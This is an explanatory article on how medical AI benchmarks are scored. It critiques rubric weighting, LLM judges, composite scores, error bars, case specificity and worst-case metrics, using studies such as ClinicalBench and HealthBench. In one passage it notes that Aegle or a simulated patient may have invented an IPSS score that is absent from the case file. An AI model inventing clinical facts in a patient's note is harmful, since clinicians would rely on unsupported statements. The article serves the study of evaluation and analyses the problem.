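Chen and colleagues compared Aegle with 18 alternatives. Fourteen are single models, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-Max. The other four run on DeepSeek-V3.2, as Aegle does. Two of these four are prompting methods. *Chain of thought* has the model reason step by step, and *tree of thoughts* has it explore several lines of reasoning and choose between them. The other two, MDAgents and MedAgents, are earlier medical systems in which several models cooperate.

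Most of the cases come from ClinicalBench, which has 1,500 from Chinese hospital records, covering 24 departments and 150 diseases. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) describes the original tasks, in which a model picks the right department from a list of 24, names possible diseases from the history and physical examination, and rules out similar ones. Chen and colleagues had the doctor model interview a simulated patient instead, so their accuracy figures aren't comparable with earlier ClinicalBench results.

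The second dataset, RAPID-IPN, has 322 patients with abdominal pain from one hospital in eastern China. Privacy rules prevent its release, and the paper reports no diagnostic accuracy for it. The one case the paper prints is a strange example of abdominal pain, because the patient, a 73-year-old man, has difficulty urinating and a pain score of 0. A biopsy has already confirmed prostate cancer, so the case can test how well a system writes a note but leaves little to diagnose.

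### What each score is computed from

| Score | Computed from | Scored by | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEA (clinical reasoning) | The note | LLM judge, 20 items | 0 to 100 |
| SOAP (completeness of the four parts) | The note | LLM judge, 20 items | 0 to 100 |
| READ (organisation and ease of use) | The note | LLM judge, 5 items | 0 to 100 |
| chrF++ | The note and the reference note | A formula | 0 to 100 |
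| Consultation skills | The conversation | LLM judge, 6 items | 1 to 5 per item |
| Diagnostic accuracy | The final diagnosis and the reference diagnosis | Matching rule not stated | 0 to 100% |

The 53 metrics advertised in the paper are apparently the 51 rubric items in the table plus chrF++ and accuracy. The same judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks all 51 rubric items, so the metrics are far from 53 independent pieces of evidence.

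### Good notes with the wrong diagnosis

Chen and colleagues measured accuracy for only six systems, all of them running on DeepSeek-V3.2. The table shows their averages on ClinicalBench.

| System | IDEA | SOAP | READ | chrF++ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 50.51 | 38.64 | 71.73 | 17.33 | 25.60% |
| Chain of thought | 64.72 | 60.34 | 76.94 | 25.83 | 39.60% |
| Tree of thoughts | 66.53 | 62.34 | 78.46 | 25.96 | 38.00% |
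| MDAgents | 68.41 | 56.45 | 78.81 | 24.83 | 25.73% |
| MedAgents | 59.85 | 54.48 | 72.00 | 23.66 | 39.20% |
| Aegle | 72.78 | 63.02 | 77.55 | 25.83 | 46.93% |

MDAgents had the best READ score of all 19 systems and the second-best IDEA score, but it was hardly more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.2 alone. MedAgents scored lower than MDAgents on all four note metrics but was more accurate. If the researchers used all 1,500 cases, MDAgents got 386 diagnoses right, DeepSeek-V3.2 alone got 384, and MedAgents got 588.

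The IDEA rubric allows this kind of mismatch because a note with a wrong diagnosis loses only 4 to 11 of 68 raw points. MDAgents misdiagnosed about 14 more patients in every 100 than chain of thought did, which would lower its average score by only 1 or 2 points out of 100. The drop would be even smaller if the judge, GPT-4o-mini, didn't detect every mistake, and the paper doesn't report whether it has the reference diagnosis when it marks a note.

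The accuracy figures also have a weakness, because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided whether two diagnoses matched. If MDAgents tends to give broader diagnoses or long lists, a strict matching rule could account for part of its low score. Physicians could settle this by marking a sample of its diagnoses.

From the first row to the second, chain of thought raised the SOAP score by almost 22 points and chrF++ by 8.5, which is a lot for an instruction to reason step by step. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, scored lower than the plain model on all four note metrics. Perhaps the chain-of-thought prompt also included more detail about what the note should contain. It is therefore safer to compare the last five rows with each other than with the first row or the other single models.

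The single models also rank differently on text overlap and note quality. Doubao-Seed-1.6 scored slightly higher than Qwen3-Max on chrF++ (18.04 to 17.73) but about ten points lower on IDEA (51.51 to 61.75). Its small chrF++ lead is probably not meaningful, because Qwen3-Max scored slightly higher on that metric in the abdominal-pain cases.

### Scoring consultation skills

The rubric for consultation skills comes from a training script for standardized patients at West China Hospital, according to *Application of Large Language Models in Medical Training Evaluation*. The rubric was designed to grade people who interview an actor. Four of its six items cover the interview itself: how orderly it is, whether it mixes open and closed questions sensibly, whether the interviewer verifies the answers, and whether the language is plain. The other two cover speech and friendliness.

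Some of these items barely distinguish between language models. On the item for conversation order, 18 of the 19 systems averaged between 3.99 and 4.04 on ClinicalBench, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 3.88. A conversation gets 5 if it has a clear beginning, middle and end, and 3 if it is mostly orderly but the beginning and end are unclear. The rubric defines 4 only as between the two, and the judge apparently gave almost every conversation that mark.

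The speech item covers whether the doctor talks at a comfortable speed and in a comfortable tone. A written conversation has no speaking speed, and readers can only infer its tone from the words. The judge still scored the item, and 18 systems averaged at least 4.89. Gemini 2.5 got 4.38. Its conversations averaged almost 30 turns and it also did badly on other items, so the judge may have been penalising it for something else, such as repetition.

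The high marks for verification are also doubtful. GPT-4o averaged 4.93 on this item, where a 5 requires comprehensive and thorough checking, but its conversations averaged only 4.6 turns.

Chen and colleagues say they combine the six items into an overall score, but they report only the separate item scores. A simple average of the six puts GLM-4.6 first with 4.73 and Aegle sixth with 4.69. The differences are tiny, and they don't support the paper's claim that Aegle consistently outperforms the other systems in consultation capability. Aegle has the highest scores for question types and friendliness and the fourth-lowest for plain language.

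These scores are also a poor guide to diagnostic accuracy. Of the six systems with accuracy figures, chain of thought has the lowest average for consultation skills but the second-highest accuracy.

### Why use several metrics at all

Each metric can detect failures that the others miss. Accuracy falls when a tidy note contains the wrong diagnosis, as in the note that attributed Ruth Adler's pain to a viral infection. The SOAP score falls when the doctor model never asks about medicines and allergies. Only the consultation-skills rubric would penalise a model that avoids both faults but confuses the patient with leading questions and unexplained terms. chrF++ is crude, but it is calculated without GPT-4o-mini, so that judge's preferences can't affect it.

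Adding a metric helps only if it measures something new. Across the 19 systems, the average IDEA and SOAP scores correlate at 0.98, so the second rubric adds almost no information for ranking them. The two rubrics overlap and the same judge applies both, so a high correlation is expected.

Checking the notes' facts against the transcript would probably have added more. For the prostate cancer case, Chen and colleagues list which important facts each system's note contains. They credit only Aegle with recording the patient's International Prostate Symptom Score, a questionnaire-based measure of urinary symptoms, but the printed case has no such score. The score may have been in a longer version of the case file, or the simulated patient or Aegle may have made it up. If it was made up, the six metrics would be unlikely to reveal this, because none of them checks for unsupported statements.

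### Adding the scores up

A *composite score* averages or weights several metrics to give readers the single number they often want. Chen and colleagues don't calculate one across their metrics, but the table shows the effect of doing so with their published scores. The first two columns are plain averages. The last two are averages taken after rescaling each metric so that the worst of the six systems gets 0 and the best gets 100.

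| System | Four note metrics | With accuracy as a fifth | Four, stretched | Five, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegle | 59.8 | 57.2 | 95.2 | 96.1 |
| Tree of thoughts | 58.3 | 54.3 | 91.1 | 84.5 |
| MDAgents | 57.1 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 68.2 |
| Chain of thought | 57.0 | 53.5 | 81.2 | 78.1 |
| MedAgents | 52.5 | 49.8 | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 alone | 44.6 | 40.8 | 0 | 0 |

MDAgents is just ahead of chain of thought on the four note metrics, but falls almost three points behind when accuracy is added as a fifth metric with equal weight. Giving accuracy a weight of about 1.2% is enough to reverse their order. MedAgents also overtakes MDAgents once accuracy makes up more than about 26% of the score.

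Composite hospital ratings have long depended on how their measures are weighted. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018) warn in *The problem with composite indicators* that a hospital could reach almost any rank with the right choice of weights. Equal weights also need justification. NHS England weighted every question in its patient experience score equally because it had no robust evidence for any other weighting, but Barclay and colleagues point out that it had no such evidence for equal weights either.

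Equal weights in a consultation benchmark can allow trade-offs that few doctors would accept. If Chen and colleagues convert READ's 25 raw points to a percentage, one extra mark on a READ item, such as headings, adds 4 points. A system that earned this extra mark on every note could then misdiagnose 60 more of the 1,500 patients and keep the same five-part average.

Metrics with a wider spread of scores also get more weight in a plain average. Among the six systems, SOAP scores range over 24 points and READ scores over only 7, so SOAP can affect the ranking more than three times as much, even though each nominally counts for a quarter. Rescaling the metrics to the same range removes this difference. MDAgents' lead over chain of thought on the note metrics then grows from 0.2 to almost 4 points, because its high READ score counts for more. However, the rescaled scores depend on which systems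 are compared, so adding one very bad system would change the scores of all the others.

Barclay and colleagues mention two other common methods, which express each score either as its distance from the average in standard deviations or as a share of the possible range. Chen and colleagues' four note metrics already use the second method, but their scores still aren't comparable, because a READ score of 26 would mean a terrible note, whereas 26 is the best chrF++ score in the study.

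Overlapping metrics also add hidden weight. IDEA and SOAP rank the systems almost identically, so a four-part average gives half its weight to nearly the same thing. Without SOAP, MDAgents moves up to second place, with 57.4 against 57.0 for tree of thoughts.

One remedy is to try several reasonable formulas and publish all the results. *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification* notes that such sensitivity analyses are uncommon for healthcare composites. It cites Baby-MONITOR, a rating of US neonatal intensive care units, as a good example. Its developers compared five ways of combining the measures and justified their choice by showing that all five gave similar results. Aegle's first place passes this kind of test because it leads in every column of the table and would stay first whatever weight accuracy received in the plain average.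 The ranks below it are much more likely to change with the formula.

### Setting minimum requirements

A composite score lets a good result on one metric make up for a bad result on another. Benchmark builders can prevent this by requiring a minimum on each. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, do so in a benchmark of 333 cases written by clinicians. To pass a case, a doctor model has to make the right diagnosis, carry out every required action, such as ordering a test, respect the limits on how it does so, and ask about every essential topic. A typical case has five required actions and four topics. For one case, the score is

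$$s = D \times W \times A \times H$$

where each letter is 1 if the model meets that requirement and 0 if it doesn't. A single failure therefore makes the whole score 0. The table shows five of the 31 models, tested by September 2026.

| Doctor model | Right diagnosis | All required actions | Essential topics covered | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
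| GPT-6-astra | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 24.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.2% | 48.7% | 84.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 27.9% | 85.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 66.4% | 12.9% | 79.5% | 3.9% |

Kimi-K2.6's diagnostic accuracy was 12 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 4.8's, but it passed more cases under the strict score because it completed the required actions more often.

An all-or-nothing score can make performance look worse than it is. If every case had five required actions and a model carried out each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all five in only $0.85^5 \approx 44\%$ of cases, about the same as Claude Opus 5. A forgotten blood test also lowers the score as much as a missed cancer. Barclay and colleagues criticise a similar measure in surgery, the "textbook outcome", which gives a patient 0 for any bad outcome, from a longer hospital stay to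 death. A better design might fail a case only for dangerous mistakes and otherwise give partial credit.

Minimum requirements also cover only what the benchmark checks. Fang and colleagues describe a case involving a dangerous heart rhythm, which both GPT-6-astra and Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained for the task, passed. GPT-6-astra asked focused questions and explained why the patient needed to be admitted. Qwen3-4B covered the same topics but later produced incoherent statements.

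Readers can't calculate this kind of score from Chen and colleagues' averages, which don't show which notes went with which diagnoses. But the averages do show that if a pass required both the right diagnosis and a good note, MDAgents could pass at most 25.73% of cases, however low the standard for the note. Publishing the scores for each case would let other researchers try different requirements.

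### Reporting a profile

The alternative is to report the scores separately. *Methods to derive composite indicators used for quality and safety measurement*, a scoping review, cites an assessment by the Health Foundation in England, which concluded that composite scores for general practice should be discouraged and suggested letting users choose from a menu of indicators. A hospital that wants help with notes and a health service that wants help with diagnosis could then look at different scores.

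*CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 metrics for each of nine models in a simulated hospital. GPT-5 did best on diagnosis, on obtaining information from patients and on record keeping (94.48). But it ordered far too many tests, so it came last for how well its tests matched those in the real case (3.13) and for how many of the results it used (6.96). A plain average of the 13 metrics would put GLM-4.5-Air first with 56.4 and GPT-5 second with 54.2, hiding both GPT-5's better diagnoses and its wasteful testing.

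A profile can also become too long to read. *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) scores conversations on 105 dimensions, each from 1 to 4. It covers nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 7,097 conversations with 366 simulated patients. To make the results manageable, it groups the dimensions into 29 categories and then into seven broad areas, such as communication and patient safety.

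Detailed scores help developers find specific weaknesses, which are easier to act on than a low overall score. The OpenAI models, for example, had the highest scores in every broad area except communication, but scored 20% or less for conciseness and for managing their questions.

Fajardo and colleagues convert the marks to percentages so that 1 becomes 0% and 4 becomes 100%. GPT-5's 60 to 70% in core medical competence therefore sounds considerably worse than the average mark it represents, which is about 3 out of 4.

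Grouping the dimensions brings back the weighting problem on a smaller scale. Eight of the 105 dimensions are called "personalization", each for a different kind of advice, so an average of all 105 would count tailoring advice to the patient eight times. Gemini 2.5 models did all the judging, including when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the model being judged. Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how well the judges agree with medical experts across all the dimensions.

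The number of patients behind each score also varies. The study's most prominent finding is that all nine models did badly at *differential diagnosis*, listing and ranking the possible causes of a patient's symptoms. But the four dimensions for this skill apply only to patients seeking a diagnosis. There were 24 of these among the 366 patients, 12 with anxiety and 12 with depression. The finding may be right, but the study didn't test it on patients who came with chest pain, a rash or a seizure.

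## Variation between cases and between runs

Chen and colleagues report that Aegle's average IDEA score, which measures clinical reasoning, was 72.78 ± 10.16. The 10.16 is the standard deviation across cases, which describes how far the scores of individual notes typically lie from the average. It is not a margin of error for the average itself, which is probably accurate to within about half a point.

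### Four meanings of "plus or minus"

The number after a ± sign can describe at least four kinds of variation.

| Kind of variation | Example with Ruth Adler | With more cases |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across cases | Adler's note scores 80 and the next patient's scores 55 | Stays about the same |
| Spread across repeated runs | The model interviews Adler twice, and the notes score 80 and 62 | Stays about the same |
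| Uncertainty of the average | A different set of patients would have given an average of 71 instead of 73 | Shrinks |
| Disagreement between judges | One judge gives Adler's note 80 and another gives it 68 | Stays about the same |

Papers don't always make clear which measure of variation they report, and some use several. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 2,069 open-ended clinical questions. The error bars in one chart are 95% confidence intervals, while those in another are the standard deviation across three runs of the judge. The paper also gives an average score of 57.2% ± 24.5% across the six models, where the 24.5 appears to be the spread between models.

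Error bars from AI companies mostly show standard errors, according to the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. A bar of one standard error on each side is about half as long as a 95% confidence interval, so results look more certain than they are to readers who expect the interval. According to the same post, only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test.

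### The formulas

If a model's scores on $n$ cases are $x_1$ to $x_n$ and their average is $\bar{x}$, the standard deviation across cases is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

and the standard error of the average is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval for a mean score is $\bar{x} \pm 1.96 \times SE$, where $SE$ is the standard error. Quadrupling the number of cases halves the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged. When each case is scored as right or wrong, as in diagnostic accuracy, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the number of cases.

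When two models take the same cases, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting their scores case by case. The standard error of the average difference is then

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,r\,s_A s_B$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. Suppose models A and B each write four notes:

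| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 75 | 12.9 |
| Model B | 55 | 66 | 74 | 85 | 70 | 12.7 |
| Difference | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |

The standard error of the 5-point difference is 9.0 without pairing, so A's lead could easily be luck. Pairing reduces it to 0.4, because the same cases were hard for both models and the subtraction removes that shared difficulty. Real scores are never this closely matched, but Miller argues that they are usually correlated to some degree, so pairing makes a comparison more precise without adding cases.

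All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that the standard error tripled when he accounted for questions sharing a passage. Medical benchmarks can have the same problem. *NPCBench* (2026), which covers a cancer of the upper throat, includes 103 consultations based on 42 cases.

ClinicalBench has 1,500 cases but only 150 diseases, or about ten cases per disease. A model that misses one case of a disease may well miss the others. If all ten cases of a disease always got the same score, the standard error would be about three times as large as the formula for independent cases gives. That matters if the aim is to predict how a model would do on other diseases.

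### Three examples from one table

The following calculations use Chen and colleagues' published averages and standard deviations. They assume that every system was tested on all 1,500 cases and that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Both assumptions are uncertain, because all the published accuracy figures would also fit a test on 750 cases, and the shape of a distribution can't be inferred from averages.

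**IDEA: Aegle 72.78 ± 10.16, MDAgents 68.41 ± 9.61.** The difference is 4.37 points. Its standard error without pairing is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10.16^2 + 9.61^2}{1500}} = 0.36$$

so the averages are about 12 standard errors apart, and chance in the choice of cases can't explain Aegle's lead. On a single case, however, the relevant spread is not divided by $\sqrt{1500}$. If the two systems' scores are independent, the difference on one case has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10.16^2 + 9.61^2} = 14.0$. The average lead is only 0.31 of that, which means that Aegle writes the higher-scoring note on about 62% of cases.

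If the scores correlate at 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 9.9 and Aegle beats MDAgents in about 67% of cases. With 750 cases instead of 1,500, the gap would be about 9 standard errors, but the 62% and 67% win rates would not change. Part of the spread comes from the judge's inconsistency, so a more consistent judge would probably find Aegle ahead more often.

Aegle's SOAP scores averaged 63.02 ± 5.57, and those for tree of thoughts averaged 62.34 ± 6.64. These averages are nearly equal, and Aegle would score higher in only about 53% of cases if the scores were independent and normally distributed. The low ends of the distributions differ more. A score of 50 is 2.34 standard deviations below Aegle's average but only 1.86 below the average for tree of thoughts. With normally distributed scores, about 1.0% of Aegle's notes would score below 50, compared with 3.2% for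 tree of thoughts, or roughly 15 notes compared with 47.

This calculation depends much more than the first on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. If a few consultations fail completely, for example because the system stops after two questions, there will be more very low scores than a normal distribution predicts. Finding out how many of each system's notes score below 50 would require the scores for individual cases.

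**Accuracy: Aegle 46.93%.** The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4693 \times 0.5307}{1500}} = 0.0129$$

and the 95% interval is about ±2.5 points, from 44.4% to 49.5%. With 750 cases it would be ±3.6. Aegle's lead of 7 points over chain of thought is about four standard errors even without pairing. But chain of thought (39.60%), MedAgents (39.20%) and tree of thoughts (38.00%) are too close to rank.

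The standard deviation would add no information here, because for a right-or-wrong score it depends only on the average. For Aegle, which averaged 46.93%, it would be 49.9 points.

None of these intervals covers systematic errors. If GPT-4o-mini, the judge, scores Aegle higher because of its style, adding cases would narrow the intervals without removing that bias.

### Consistently mediocre

A system's scores can have a small standard deviation and still be low. Of the 19 systems in the table, DeepSeek-V3.2 on its own has the smallest standard deviation in IDEA scores, 8.61, around an average of 50.51. If scores were normally distributed, 48% of its notes would score below 50, compared with about 1% of Aegle's, even though Aegle's scores are more spread out.

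The spread also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of easy and hard cases. A model averages 80 on the easy ones and 60 on the hard ones, with a standard deviation of only 5 within each group. The two group averages each lie 10 points from the overall average of 70, so the overall standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{5^2 + 10^2} = 11.2$$

The model is quite predictable once we know how hard the case is, but the published standard deviation makes it look more than twice as unpredictable. The same model would have a standard deviation of 5 on a benchmark with only easy cases, so it is risky to compare standard deviations from different benchmarks. Even on the same cases, a model may have a larger standard deviation because it does very well on the easy ones, which is not a fault.

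### What exams taught medical schools

Medical educators faced this problem with human candidates. In the early 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched experienced doctors and students interview standardized patients, hoping to find a general skill of clinical problem-solving. But success on one problem was a poor predictor of success on the next, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 (Norman, 2005, *Research in clinical reasoning*). Arthur Elstein called this content specificity, and many researchers now call it *case specificity*.

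The correlation determines how many cases an exam needs. *Reliability* measures how reproducible candidates' scores are, from 0 to 1. If scores on any two cases correlate at $r$, the reliability of an average over $k$ cases is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

An exam needs about 10 cases to reach a reliability of 0.80 if the correlation between scores on different cases is 0.3, 16 if it is 0.2 and 36 if it is 0.1. *Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) describes 0.80 as the usual minimum.

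Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth list OSCE reliability as 0.54 after one hour of testing, 0.69 after two, 0.82 after four and 0.90 after eight. The reliability of an oral exam based on patient cases, which is much less standardised, rose from 0.50 after one hour to 0.90 after eight. They conclude that the OSCE is reliable mainly because it has many varied short stations, and much less because of its checklists and uniform conditions. Each method's figures come from a single study, so the small differences between methods mean little.

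*Generalizability theory* extends this idea by dividing the variance in scores among its sources. In the simplest version, with one score per candidate and case, the parts are

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{candidate}} + \sigma^2_{\text{case}} + \sigma^2_{\text{candidate} \times \text{case}}$$

The candidate part reflects general ability, and the case part reflects that some cases are harder for everyone. The last part is large if one candidate does well on chest pain and badly on headaches while another does the reverse. It also contains any unexplained error. Designers can add parts for examiners or exam sites, then calculate whether more cases or more examiners would improve the exam more.

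Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, separated the sources of variance in the scores of 278 medical students in Mexico City, who each went through 18 stations. General differences between students accounted for only 4.8% of the variance. Another 51% came from students doing better or worse at particular stations than their general ability and the station's difficulty would predict, including unexplained error. The standard deviation was about 4 points for general ability and about 14 points for these station-specific differences.

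Averaging over 18 stations shrinks the second part. The standard formula gives

$$\frac{17.7}{17.7 + 187.4/18} = 0.63$$

where 17.7 and 187.4 are the two variances. Trejo-Mejía and colleagues report 0.93, which doesn't follow from their published variances in any simple way. They cite other OSCE studies with values between 0.51 and 0.78, so 0.63 would be unremarkable.

Researchers disagree about what causes case specificity. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) analysed a test with several questions per case and found that about 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions within a case. Kreiter and Bergus, in *Case Specificity*, ask whether imprecise measurement partly explains it. Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical competence*, found that general problem-solving ability matters as well as specific knowledge. Exam designers need many cases whichever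 explanation is right, because a larger sample also averages out measurement error.

A benchmark of 1,500 cases is far larger than any OSCE, so case specificity has little effect on its overall averages. It matters more for MEDPI's differential diagnosis scores, which are based on 24 patients, or for a study with ten scenarios. Leading models may also be closer in ability than medical students are. Differences between models would then make up less of the variance in scores, and a benchmark would need more cases to rank them. Pairing results by case removes differences in difficulty that all models share, but not those specific to one model and one case.

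### Running the same case again

A language model can give a different answer each time it gets the same input. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists several causes, including the random choice of words, small differences in hardware calculations, and the evaluation procedure. A simulated consultation adds another cause, because the patient is also a language model. If the doctor model asks about Adler's legs in one run and her medicines in another, the two conversations may remain different to the end.

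In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler task of writing notes from finished transcripts. Twelve models each wrote ten notes for each of 112 role-played visits from ACI-Bench. The researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero and compared all 45 pairs of each model's notes for each visit. The table shows the median results for six of the models.

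| Model | Identical pairs | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the reference note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100 | 80.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 100 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 100 | 85.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 96.9 | 86.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 97.4 | 87.3 |

The last two columns are BERTScores. Llama 3.1 70B's 80% is consistent with nine identical notes and one different one. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, wrote exactly the same note every time, and its notes were the least similar to the clinicians'.

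Carandang and colleagues conclude that the models' notes kept the same meaning even when the wording changed. BERTScore is weak evidence for this, because two notes could have a similarity of 97 even if one said "left calf" and the other "right calf". A better test would be to split the ten notes into facts and count those that appear in some runs but not in others. The models also date from 2024, and many chatbots don't let users set the temperature.

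Setting the temperature to zero isn't a good way to make a benchmark more precise. In an idealised true-or-false example, Miller shows that it can triple the smallest achievable variance. A model that is right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another becomes always right on the first and always wrong on the second. This removes the variation between runs, which more runs could average out anyway, but increases the differences between questions, which more runs can't reduce.

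Repeating the benchmark on the same cases shows how much the average score changes from run to run, but not how much it would change with another set of equally good cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that some published error bars include only the run-to-run variation.

### The worst of several attempts

An average can hide an occasional terrible answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, therefore also includes a worst-case test, which scores the worst of several answers to the same question. If a model has given $N$ answers, with scores sorted from lowest $s_{(1)}$ to highest $s_{(N)}$, the expected worst score among $k$ answers drawn at random is

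$$W_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N-k+1} \frac{\binom{N-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}\, s_{(i)}$$

The fraction is the probability that answer $i$ is the worst of the $k$ drawn. With $k = 1$, $W_k$ is the ordinary average of the scores, and with $k = N$ it is the lowest score. The benchmark score is the average of $W_k$ over all questions.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the average HealthBench score rose from 0.32 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 0.60 for o3. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was a third lower, which would reduce a score of 0.60 to about 0.40.

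Wang, Tang and their colleagues used the same measure in mid-2025, with ten answers to each of 60 questions. MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, scored highest at every $k$ but still lost about a third of its score by $k = 10$. It comes from Medlinker, which employs the study's first author. DeepSeek-R1 fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 at small values of $k$ to about 0.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds of their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended below 0.1, but its ordinary scores in this study were at or near zero on several criteria, so a technical fault such as cut-off answers seems possible. None of these results covers a model from 2026.

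A worst-case score needs careful interpretation because it can differ widely between models with the same average accuracy. Suppose one model gives the right diagnosis in nine of its ten runs on every case, while another is right in all ten runs on 90% of cases and wrong in all ten on the rest. Both are right in 90% of runs, but if the score counts only the worst run on each case, the first model scores 0% and the second 90%.

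| | Average | Worst of 2 | Worst of 5 | Worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong once in ten runs on every case | 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Always wrong on one case in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A patient whose case is drawn at random from the benchmark has a 10% risk of a wrong diagnosis with either model. The worst-case score makes the first model look far more dangerous, but its errors are easier to detect, because a hospital could run the model three times and look for disagreement. The second model would repeat its mistake each time. The worst-case score therefore measures consistency well, but it can't replace checking which cases a model always gets wrong.

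Taking the worst of ten scores also exaggerates a judge's mistakes. If an LLM judge occasionally marks a good answer far too low, the ordinary average hardly changes, but that mark becomes the worst of the ten. Researchers should have someone reread the lowest-scoring answers before attributing the low scores to the model.

### How much the judges disagree

Agreement between judges depends on what they are judging. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two patient actors completed the same ten scenarios with primary care physicians and two AI systems. Kendall's tau between the actors' rankings was 0.92 for the total rubric score and 0.88 for history taking. The actors agreed poorly on more subjective qualities, such as explaining information clearly. Since each actor held separate consultations, some of the disagreement may reflect differences between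 the conversations.

Small samples make agreement hard to measure. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests how well models explain discharge instructions to simulated patients. Physicians rated the same 20 conversations, and the 95% interval for the average rank correlation was −0.09 to 0.49 between physicians and 0.07 to 0.46 between the judge and the physicians. These results are compatible with almost no agreement on which conversations were better. Most of the conversations got a 4 or 5 from both the physicians and the judge, so the raters agreed that the general standard was good.

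The best judge can also change with the sample. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with physicians most often on 548 rubric decisions in *NPCBench*, at 81.4%, but Qwen3.6-27B came first on a broader set of 1,013 decisions, at 77.8%.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applied generalizability theory to 330 automated raters that used different models, wordings and formats. The choice of rater accounted for more of the variation in scores than the person being assessed. Each rater's marks for separate symptoms were consistent with each other, but this consistency had almost no correlation with how well the rater identified depression (0.02). Agreement between repeated runs was a much better predictor (0.76). Benchmark builders could use agreement between runs as a cheap first check on an LLM judge before they pay physicians to mark a sample.

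### What a benchmark should report

For each important comparison, a benchmark should give the paired difference, its interval and the share of cases on which each model did better. If Aegle's and MDAgents' scores correlated at 0.5, the entry for IDEA would be +4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 3.9 to 4.9 and a better note on 67% of cases. Publishing the scores for every case would let readers calculate these figures for any pair of models.

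Results by specialty are useful because models have different strengths. In Wang, Tang and their colleagues' study, no model led in all 26 departments. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had relatively low safety scores in obstetrics and psychiatry but was competitive in several kinds of surgery. However, ClinicalBench has 1,500 cases across 24 departments, or only about 62 per department if they are evenly divided. An accuracy of 47% in one department would then have a 95% confidence interval of about ±12 points. Comparing two equally good systems in all 24 departments would also produce about one statistically significant difference by chance.

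Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual standard error formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, works for benchmarks with thousands of cases but gives poor estimates of uncertainty below a few hundred. If a model gets 20 out of 20 cases right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get the same score about one time in 20. Exact methods for small samples avoid this problem.

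Reports should also describe the worst notes, for example by giving the share that score below a fixed threshold or contain a serious error. In *NPCBench*, GPT-5.1 had the best average rubric score, 58.4, but the judge found major errors in 14.6% of its responses. Zhou and colleagues publish the whole distribution of scores for each model and for the physicians. With 1,500 cases, the lowest 1% is 15 notes, which a physician could read in an afternoon to find out what went wrong.

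Repeated runs are useful mainly when cases are scarce. In one of Miller's examples, where case difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, running every case twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average by a third, and running every case four times reduces it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Wang, the Meta researcher, estimates that on a coding test with 164 questions, two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and many runs.

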